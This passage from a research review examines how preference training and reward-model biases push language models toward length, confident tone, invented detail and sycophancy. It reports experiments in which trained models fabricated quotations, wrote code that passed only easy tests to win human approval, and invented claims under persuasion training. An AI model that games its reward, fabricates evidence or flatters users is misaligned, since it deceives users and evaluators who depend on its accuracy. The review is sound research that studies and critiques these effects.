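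They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B, an open chat model from Meta that already used lists and bold text heavily. Both features became more common with every reward model they tried, including the one trained without planted pairs, so deleting formatted examples from the preference data did not stop the increase. The experiment follows formatting from data to reward model to policy, but the planted pairs only stand in for real raters. They also make the link between format and preference perfectly consistent, which it is not in ordinary data.

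### Length and style control on leaderboards

Public leaderboards have the same weakness as reward models, because they also turn pairwise choices into scores. A developer who wants a better ranking can train a model to write in the style that wins votes. Zhang and colleagues found heavy use of lists and bold text among high-ranking models on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard where GPT-4 compares each model's answers with a reference model's.

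Both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena have offered corrected scores since 2024. AlpacaEval's length-controlled version estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. Chatbot Arena's style control adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ × d)))

Here s is a model's score, d is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that style carries across all votes. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a gap of 0.41, and A's answers are longer by an amount worth 0.30 across the whole leaderboard. The remaining gap of 0.11 means A would win about 53% of votes if the answers were equally long.

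This correction treats everything that correlates with length as style. If a model's answers are long because they include steps that others leave out, the correction removes some of the credit the model earned. It also doesn't adjust for features missing from the formula, such as a confident tone. And it changes only the leaderboard rankings, so a reward model trained on the same votes will still learn the voters' style preferences unless its developer makes a similar adjustment.

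### Confidence hides errors from raters

Anyone can see an answer's length and formatting. An overconfident tone is more troubling because it can keep a rater from noticing that the answer is wrong.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, some to be authoritative and persuasive and others to be cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers themselves checked 300 of the examples more carefully for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers.

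Crowdworkers also made the opposite mistake, reporting more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims, so the crowdworkers were wrong about which style was more accurate. The comparison leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers. The researchers' own annotations are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing, but that alone seems unlikely to have reversed the order.

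A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answer seemed. Assertiveness may have raised the scores, or good answers may tend to sound assertive. In a related experiment, refusals to help affected overall scores most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize wrong answers less than refusals.

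Hosking and colleagues describe their evidence about trained policies as preliminary. At the same level of rated quality, answers from Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores with another method. The two models also differ in size, data and maker.

### Reward models penalise hedging

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor stated confidence. They made two copies of responses from a standard test set, adding a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for responses that the test set marked as the worse of a pair.

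Current reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some multiple-choice answers. A good reward model would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model, so in this case the newer models did worse than the old one.

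All five models also scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones overall, although AllenAI-Llama-8B did the reverse on one of the four test sets. On multiple-choice maths, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. Both answers were wrong, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in scores.

A penalty for hedging could still be defensible if it were larger when the reward model could identify the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B showed little of this difference. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not. AllenAI-Llama-8B did better, especially on trivia questions, where the corresponding rates were 84.6% and 23.5%. Fein and colleagues also appended a low, medium or high confidence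 label to each answer and recorded which label scored highest. The correlation between that label and whether the reward model got the question right was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa.

### Calibration before and after training

Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. Leng and colleagues compared it before and after preference training with PPO or DPO by asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the ratings were spread out before training and bunched near the top of the scale afterwards.

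They summarised the mismatch as expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

The paper concludes that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but its detailed results are more mixed. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six datasets, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. For Mistral-7B, calibration error changed by less than 1.5 points on three of the datasets.

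Rising accuracy explains the Llama results. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% while calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points, which implies that average confidence rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.6%. The model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.51 before training and 0.52 after on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

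That version of PPO did not include prompts for the model to state its confidence during training, so the reward model had little opportunity to reward high confidence scores. A second version used the same uncorrected reward model but added a request for confidence to a quarter of single-turn prompts. Llama's implied average confidence without step-by-step reasoning then reached 99% to 100% on all six datasets. On GSM8K, the model was right 10.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 89.5 points, so it was stating full confidence in essentially every answer. The measure of how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fell to 0.50.

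This second version is the better evidence that a policy exploits a reward model's bias towards confident language. Ordinary preference training of the same model had a smaller effect, which an improvement in accuracy could hide. However, the policies were small models from 2024, and the 2026 measurements by Fein and colleagues cover only reward models. They show that the pressure towards confident language remains, but not how much it has shaped the assistants people now use.

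Calibration can also refer to the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which users do not normally see. Earlier studies that Leng and colleagues cite found that these probabilities were also overconfident after RLHF, possibly because training concentrates probability on fewer outputs. One kind of confidence can change without the other, so a model's written answers might all express certainty even if its probabilities are reasonably well calibrated.

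### Searching for biases nobody thought to test

All the tests so far began with a feature researchers already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to look for new ones in Skywork-Llama-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2.

The search starts with prompts on one topic and a sample of responses with their reward scores. A language model suggests features that seem to go with high scores. Other models then edit responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward score but makes the response worse according to the judge. The most promising candidates go through further rounds of variation. Across 20 topics, the search and a manual check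 produced 17 candidates, of which ten held up on new prompts.

The reward model's oddest preference was for triple spaces between words. The finding began with one response that happened to contain a typo. The reward model penalised typos and doubled words, but its score rose when the search tried extra spacing. In the final round of the search, triple spacing raised the average reward by 0.41 on questions about the assistant's political opinions, while the judge chose the triple-spaced version 3% of the time. The reward model preferred triple spacing on many conversational topics, but not all.

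A 60 to 40 preference among raters would produce a reward gap of 0.41. No one thinks raters like triple spaces, so this gap is the reward model's own error rather than a human blind spot. It may also do little damage in practice, because ordinary chat models almost never put three spaces between words, and training at moderate pressure has little to amplify when a behaviour starts out that rare.

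A more serious problem is that the reward model favoured invented detail. In the search, it favoured a short quotation attributed to an official on questions about plausible events that never happened. The researchers then tested invented details directly by asking for specifics that were false but not obviously so. These raised the average reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs.

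Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1. If a model invented such details in 5% of its answers and every case had this gap, training at β = 1 would raise the share to about 40%. This is an illustration, since Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did not train a policy or measure human ratings. Raters who cannot check an event might well reward specific falsehoods about it, but the bias could also have arisen within the reward model, as the triple spaces presumably did.

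*RewardExplainer* (2026), a later search, examined 50 pairs of responses scored by another open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. It found six likely exploits, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed as a number. Rewarding models for stating probabilities may therefore not fix overconfidence, since a figure such as "80% likely" can earn reward by sounding careful even when it is inaccurate.

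### When a surface feature is a fair sign of quality

None of these features is bad in itself. A list suits a set of instructions, and an answer to a hard question may need several paragraphs, so a reward model that ignored length and layout would score answers less accurately. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B favoured lists on requests for how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, which looks more like a response to the task than a general bias.

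Fein and colleagues propose a workable standard for length, which is that verbosity alone should never lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one. The model may still be sensitive to length. This standard is easy to apply to maths. It is harder to apply to advice or explanation, which make up most of what people ask chat models for, because nobody can hold correctness constant there while varying the length.

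Singhal and colleagues found one way around this difficulty on Stack. They removed pairs of answers until longer and shorter answers were equally likely to win, then trained a new reward model and policy. The new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 under standard training, and simulated judges preferred them 57% of the time, so much of the extra length was evidently unnecessary. The method failed on WebGPT, where the accuracy of the reward model trained on balanced data fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. Either length was a real sign of quality in that dataset, or the reward model had learned little besides length.

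Relying on a confident speaker is reasonable when the speaker sounds less confident about things they don't know. In Hosking and colleagues' data, confidence was a poor guide to correctness, since the cautious answers contained fewer errors. Answers in complex language tended to be more accurate, but the complexity had no significant effect on how many errors the crowdworkers counted.

Training can then remove whatever information the model's tone still gave about whether an answer was correct. Suppose a model hedges on half its answers, and is right 90% of the time when it sounds sure and 50% of the time when it hedges. If training removes every hedge and changes nothing else, the model is still right 70% of the time overall, but the user can no longer tell from its tone which answers to check.

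## Does training on ratings make wrong answers more convincing to people?

Testing whether training on ratings leads people to accept more wrong answers requires human evaluators. They judge a model's outputs from before and after training, using questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues ran the central experiment of this kind, with about 150 hours of human evaluation, and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They found that people accepted many more wrong outputs after training. A later re-examination of their code found serious problems in the training set-up, which limit how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF.

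### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Panels of three to five readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept only the correct option and the wrong option that had attracted the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output. The problems had 34 tests on average.

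The researchers trained against three rewards:

- The task-specific reading reward came from a reward model fitted to human judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The people who made those judgements had no time limit.
- The general reading reward came from a reward model fitted to about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. There were too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so this rule imitated the simple tests that evaluators had written in the pilot. It correlated at 0.59 with the verdicts of the student programmers, nearly as well as their verdicts correlated with each other.

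The reading models started from Llama 2 7B and the programming model from DeepSeek-Coder 7B, both of which are open. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then PPO, and was compared before and after PPO.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. At 250 words a minute, they could read only about a fifth of a passage in that time, so they had to search it for the relevant lines. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had already dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever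 the model argued.

Reading evaluators received $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, payment ranged from $1 for a wrong verdict to $9 for a correct one, both given with full confidence. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice.

### Approval rose but accuracy did not

The table shows what changed after training. Approval is the share of outputs that evaluators accepted, and the error rate is the share of their verdicts that were wrong.

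| Setting | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. A developer who tracked only human approval would have seen progress in all three settings.

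The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct, is the most direct measure of whether wrong answers have become more convincing. It can mislead when training changes which questions a model gets wrong, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated it only on questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training.

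The false positive rate also rises if evaluators approve more of everything, but the error rate helps to rule that out. About half of the reading answers were correct, so an equal rise in approval for right and wrong answers would have left the error rate almost unchanged. It rose by 7 points under one reward and 16 under the other, so wrong answers gained more approval than right ones. About a third of the starting model's programs were correct. An equal 18-point rise in approval for right and wrong programs would have raised the error rate by 5 to 6 points, but it rose by 14. These comparisons are rough because the false positive rate covers only some of the questions.

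Evaluators on the reading task were wrong 41% to 43% of the time before the model's training, only a little better than guessing between two options. Their error rate under the task-specific reward was 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. They may be easier to mislead than people who have time to read the passage.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. On the reading task, they rose for 71% of evaluators under the task-specific reward and 76% under the general one. On programs, they rose for 90%, but the programming result comes from only ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

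Carelessness does not explain this result either. Reading evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. With the trained model, more evaluators accepted wrong answers to reading questions with full confidence, while wrong verdicts on programs increased mainly at 75% confidence.

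### What the wrong outputs looked like

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the trained version did it better. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model supported a wrong answer with a general argument that publishers would save money. After training, it supported the same answer with quotations containing dollar figures for the benefits to the British, American and Australian economies. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator accepted the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

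The trained model also chose more persuasive real quotations. For a story about beings called Belphins, both versions wrongly said they were an alien race, quoting the text as support. One evaluator noticed that the first version's quotation did not rule out that they were robots. Another accepted the trained version's selective quotations as sufficient evidence, despite having the passage available to check.

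Some arguments became more convincing because they became consistent. Before training, the model sometimes defended one option and then drifted into defending the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject its answer. After training, it usually kept to the option it had chosen, so when that option was wrong, evaluators had one less sign of the error.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Those from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the evaluator approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, and rejected the starting model's, which passed 58.3%. The starting model had put part of the work in a separate function, where the mistake was easy to find. The trained model had written nested loops that were hard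 to follow, so the evaluator relied on their own tests, which the program passed.

More generally, the trained model's incorrect programs contained fewer helper functions and more branching paths. They were also less likely to read past the end of a list, a common error that the students often checked for first. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded passing easy tests, and the students happened to write easy tests.

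### Training on correctness instead

Reinforcement learning might make outputs more convincing regardless of what it rewards, for example by making them more fluent. To check this, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct option and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task.

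Correctness rose on both tasks. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards. When judging programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. On reading questions, they often chose "not sure" because the arguments for the model's answers were generally unconvincing.

For programs, this is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, because the two training runs rewarded the same kind of output and differed in how thoroughly they tested it. The control for the reading task changed more than the reward's accuracy. It rewarded only the choice of option, so nothing encouraged the model to write more convincing arguments, whether sound or not. It therefore can't show what would happen if a reward model judged the arguments accurately.

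### Stories cut too short to answer the questions

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the experiment's original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR's blog track. They had planned to extend the experiment to feedback from AI judges, and started with the reading task and the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell a little. But their trained models each chose one letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model supplied with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

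These one-letter answers made Chandna and colleagues suspicious, so they examined the code and found that it cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to 482. They used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories as insufficient. GPT-4o can make mistakes on this check, but it chose the correct option more than 90% of the time when it had the full story.

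The reward models had even less information. During policy training, both scored the model's argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, with none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on human judgements without the accompanying stories. It could learn how a correct argument tends to sound, but it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

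Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper does not mention these features of the set-up. That is slightly too strong, since an appendix lists the reward models' inputs, which do not include the story. But the main text presents the method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and few readers would guess from it that a model answering questions about a story was mostly not given the relevant part.

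The programming task had a milder version of the problem. A 384-token limit cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases. The programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect on programs.

### With the full story, accuracy rose

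Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reading reward, this time giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B to handle the longer inputs. They also asked the policy to reason before answering instead of answering first, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The new instructions described a system for marking quotations that matched the story exactly, and told the reward model not to trust the rest.

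With the information available, training on the same kind of general reward mainly taught the model to answer correctly. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

It is less clear which change mattered. In a further run, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but went back to giving the policy shortened stories and the reward model no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But they no longer saw what they call reward hacking, a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed that fall, and they did not test the two separately. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

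That definition is also narrower than the usual one, which does not require accuracy to fall. A model has still learned something other than answering correctly if its reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, which is roughly what happened in the original experiment. The extra run therefore does not show that the model stopped learning to persuade.

The re-examination also did not include human evaluators, so it shows that the corrected model was wrong less often, but not whether people would have caught its remaining mistakes. Suppose the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51% of answers would be wrong and people would accept 46.7% of those, so about 24% of all answers would mislead them. After training, 28% would be wrong and people would accept 70.2% of those, or about 20% of all answers. In this pessimistic case, people would be misled slightly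 less often overall, but a person who received a wrong answer would be much more likely to believe it.

The rerun covered one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not test the task-specific reading reward, but it shares the faults they corrected, and they see no reason why it would behave differently. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how strongly that incentive operates in a normal pipeline.

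### The original authors' reply

The original authors replied in the December 2025 version of the re-examination, describing the experiment as a "model organism", a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study the consequences. They say they designed the flaws in the reward models but not the effect on people. They never instructed the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. Every reward model has flaws, so a flawed reward does not by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional.

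This fairly answers the charge that they deliberately produced misleading models, but it does not settle whether the experiment represents standard practice. The original paper based its claim to novelty on using ordinary training methods, whereas earlier studies had used rewards designed to be hacked. If the missing story was a planned flaw, that contrast is much weaker.

The paper also defends withholding the story from the reward model as realistic. People with little time cannot check a long story for every answer, so a reward model that doesn't see it imitates them. Earlier studies of how to supervise capable models had also used judges who could not see the text. The paper adds that cutting inputs short is common in popular training software and at companies that cannot afford to train on long documents.

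The comparison with hurried raters is partly fair. A rater who never opens the document is in the same position as the reward model, and many real raters probably never open it. But the experiment's own evaluators had the passage and three minutes, enough time to look for a quotation and notice that it isn't there. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in one of the earlier studies had other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, a debate between opposing sides. The reward model had none of these aids, so it was probably easier to fool than the people it stood in for.

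The raters' lack of time also doesn't justify withholding the story from the model being trained. A model that summarises a report for a busy manager has normally read the report. Limited computing power is a practical reason to shorten the input, but training a model to answer questions about text it hasn't seen is still a poor method.

### What survives in each setting

In all three settings, evaluators who knew nothing about the training accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models, and the re-examination does not dispute their verdicts. The experiment shows that a model trained against an automatic substitute for human evaluators can learn to fool people without being instructed to. It is now less certain how often normal training produces this result.

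The reading result from the general reward is weak evidence about normal training, because accuracy stayed flat in the original set-up but rose substantially once the set-up was corrected. A new human study is needed to test whether training with the corrected set-up makes wrong answers more convincing. The original result still applies when neither the model nor the reward model has the relevant source.

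The same conclusion probably holds for the task-specific reading reward, though this is an inference. This setting had the largest increase in the error rate, and its reward model was trained to predict human verdicts on arguments without access to their source. Training against a reward model that has learned only what persuasive arguments sound like seems especially likely to make a model more persuasive.

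The programming result holds up best. The policy's input included the whole problem about two-thirds of the time, and training on the complete tests improved correctness, so the policy could learn more than how to pass easy tests. The main weaknesses are the use of only ten evaluators, the length limit and the artificial reward, which was based on two unit tests rather than human ratings, even if the tests predict those ratings fairly well. The experiment shows what happens when training rewards a shortcut that evaluators share, but it leaves out the step in which a reward model learns that shortcut from people.

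### Whether being right pays

The difference between the original reading experiment and the rerun suggests that training makes answers more convincing but not more accurate when either the policy or the reward model lacks the relevant part of the story. A policy without that part is right about half the time whatever it writes, so it can only improve its score by becoming more convincing. A reward model without it cannot recognise a correct answer from the evidence, so it gives almost no reward for correctness. For most of the original reading questions, both models lacked the relevant text.

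The format also required the model to choose A or B and defend the choice, so it could not earn reward by responding that it lacked the information to answer. A person who had seen only the first page of a story could give that response.

In the programming task, a program that passed the two easiest tests and failed the other 32 scored 1, the same as a correct program. Passing two tests is easier, so the reward did little to encourage fully correct programs. In the corrected reading experiment, by contrast, a model with the whole story could raise its reward by finding the right answer, and accuracy increased.

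*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a related experiment that used simulated listeners rather than people. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to change a listener's beliefs, with no reward for accuracy. Against a stubborn listener, the measured shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. On test cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, the models invented about one claim per game at first and more than six after 100 training steps.

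After those 100 steps, the models used false information at a rate of 0.73 when trained with a neutral listener and nearly 1.0 when trained with a stubborn one. The rate was probably higher with the stubborn listener because honest arguments worked less well on it, which made fabrication relatively more rewarding. But the rate was high even with the neutral listener, so giving honest arguments a chance to succeed did not prevent fabrication when lying carried no penalty.

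The quality of the evaluator also matters. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) measured how often machine evaluators accepted invalid mathematical proofs as valid. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, supplied the correct verdicts. As a model trained against the best evaluator, the share of invalid proofs that evaluator accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 25.7% at step 125. A weaker evaluator accepted 74.1% of invalid proofs by step 250, and the weakest accepted 99.6%.

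Training with a mixture of the best evaluator and Lean still produced a better prover than using Lean alone with a shorter time limit. A model can therefore improve while exploiting its evaluator to some extent, as long as finding a valid proof remains a good way to earn reward. These results come from machines judging formal proofs, so they can't be used to predict how fast human judgement would deteriorate.

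### Other studies of people

No later study appears to have repeated the central measurement, in which people judge correct and incorrect outputs from the same model before and after preference training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) still called the experiment by Wen and colleagues the closest prior result. It studies invented references, which resemble the invented quotations in the reading task because people can't tell either from real ones without checking. Even research on making solutions easier to verify often doesn't include human evaluation. For example, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a separate model to rewrite solutions in a checkable form but leaves human evaluation to future work.

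The closest large study of how training affects people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), used 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to fit a reward model that predicted how much each turn would change a person's beliefs. Selecting a chatbot's responses with this model could make the chatbot substantially more persuasive to real people. This supports one disputed step, that a reward learned from people can produce outputs that influence other people. But the study measured changes of opinion rather than errors, and people can change their opinions for good reasons. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF, but it measured evaluators' satisfaction and misleading language instead of evaluators' mistakes.

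Other experiments measure mistakes but do not vary the training. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) had people take a quiz alone or with a human or AI persuader who argued for either right or wrong answers. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told to argue for wrong answers, participants' accuracy was 55.1%, 15.1 points lower than for people working alone. Human persuaders with the same task lowered it by 7.8 points. Both Claude and the human persuaders raised accuracy when they argued for correct answers. The experiment shows that a chat model can mislead people when told to, but not that ratings taught it the skill or that it would use it without instructions.

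People may also accept wrong answers without much persuasion. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that in research at the Wharton business school, people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. In a separate study it describes, accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, though accuracy with AI rose to 16% when participants could earn money for being right. Nobody compared the same AI before and after training, so these figures can't show how much of the effect came from more convincing answers and how much from people's general readiness to trust a machine. If people often accept wrong answers from a current product, that is therefore weak evidence of exploitation unless the rate can be compared with that of an earlier version of the model.

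## Does flattery come from the ratings or from earlier training?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward answers that agree with them, and training on those preferences makes models more likely to agree. Three studies from the second half of 2026 tested this by comparing open models at different stages of training, which can show when a model became sycophantic. Their results differ, partly because they measured different behaviours. They also provide little direct evidence about human raters, because AI models made most of the preference judgements in the pipelines whose data are public.

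The usual explanation rests largely on work by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, who found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of free-form writing task. In existing human preference data, a response was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimising answers against a preference model sometimes made them less truthful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human judgements were probably part of the cause. Shapira and colleagues' amplification results explain how training could enlarge such a preference, and OpenAI blamed a bout of flattery in GPT-4o on overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

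An older result fits this explanation less well. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to write questions in which users first describe themselves and their opinions. In one, the user is a language researcher who defends research on interpreting models, then asks whether most of it is on the wrong track. Large pretrained models already tended to take the user's side, and RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency.

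Later checks gave mixed results, which Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Google's larger PaLM base models were also sycophantic, and instruction tuning made them more so. But a 2023 rerun of one of Perez and colleagues' tests found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models. Nobody has established why the companies' models differed.

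### Several behaviours share one name

Researchers use "sycophancy" for at least four behaviours, which may have different causes:

- Opinion matching: the user states a view, and the model takes the same side.
- Deference: the prompt includes a claim about the answer, and the model's answer moves towards it.
- Capitulation: the model answers correctly, the user objects, and the model changes its answer.
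- Praise and validation: the model flatters the user or their work, or offers comfort where the user needed frank advice.

Some evidence suggests that models represent different kinds of sycophancy separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, and later work reports that the two correspond to independent directions in a model's internal activity. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compares three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the three modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onwards. Some of that separation may reflect differences between the situations, since each mode responded most strongly to different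 inputs.

Tests for flattery vary, as do the behaviours they measure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five approaches: giving the user a persona, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing an image with a false description, and having a second model judge the responses. Each has a weakness. In a persona test, for example, flattery can be hard to distinguish from personalisation, because a model may reasonably adapt its answer to what it knows about the user.

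### Most of the measured sycophancy appears before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through training: OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face. They ran three tests on each model's checkpoints, or saved copies, from before and after SFT and preference training.

The first test, SycEval, used 500 maths questions and 500 medical questions. GPT-5.5 wrote rebuttals that argued for a specific wrong answer, either with no support or with a claim of expertise, an invented argument or an invented citation. The score is the share of rebuttals that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The second test reused Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, on which a score of 50% is neutral. The third, ELEPHANT, used requests for personal advice, including posts from a Reddit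 forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o judged whether each response validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer suggested (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
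| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

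In these tests, the evidence that flattery comes from training before the preference stage is strongest for personal advice. The tests measured how often models validated the user, which is the closest they come to measuring flattery in the everyday sense. Before SFT, OLMo 3 did this in 47% of its coherent responses to open-ended questions. After SFT, the figure was 84%, and preference training added only about five points. Validation also rose most before preference training in Tülu 3 and SmolLM3.

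The base models' high SycEval scores are harder to interpret. These models do not have a chat format, so Yang and colleagues gave them each rebuttal in a transcript that ended with "Revised Answer:". A text predictor would naturally continue with a different answer. The later checkpoints received the rebuttal as an ordinary chat message, so the apparent fall in sycophancy during SFT may come partly from the change in format.

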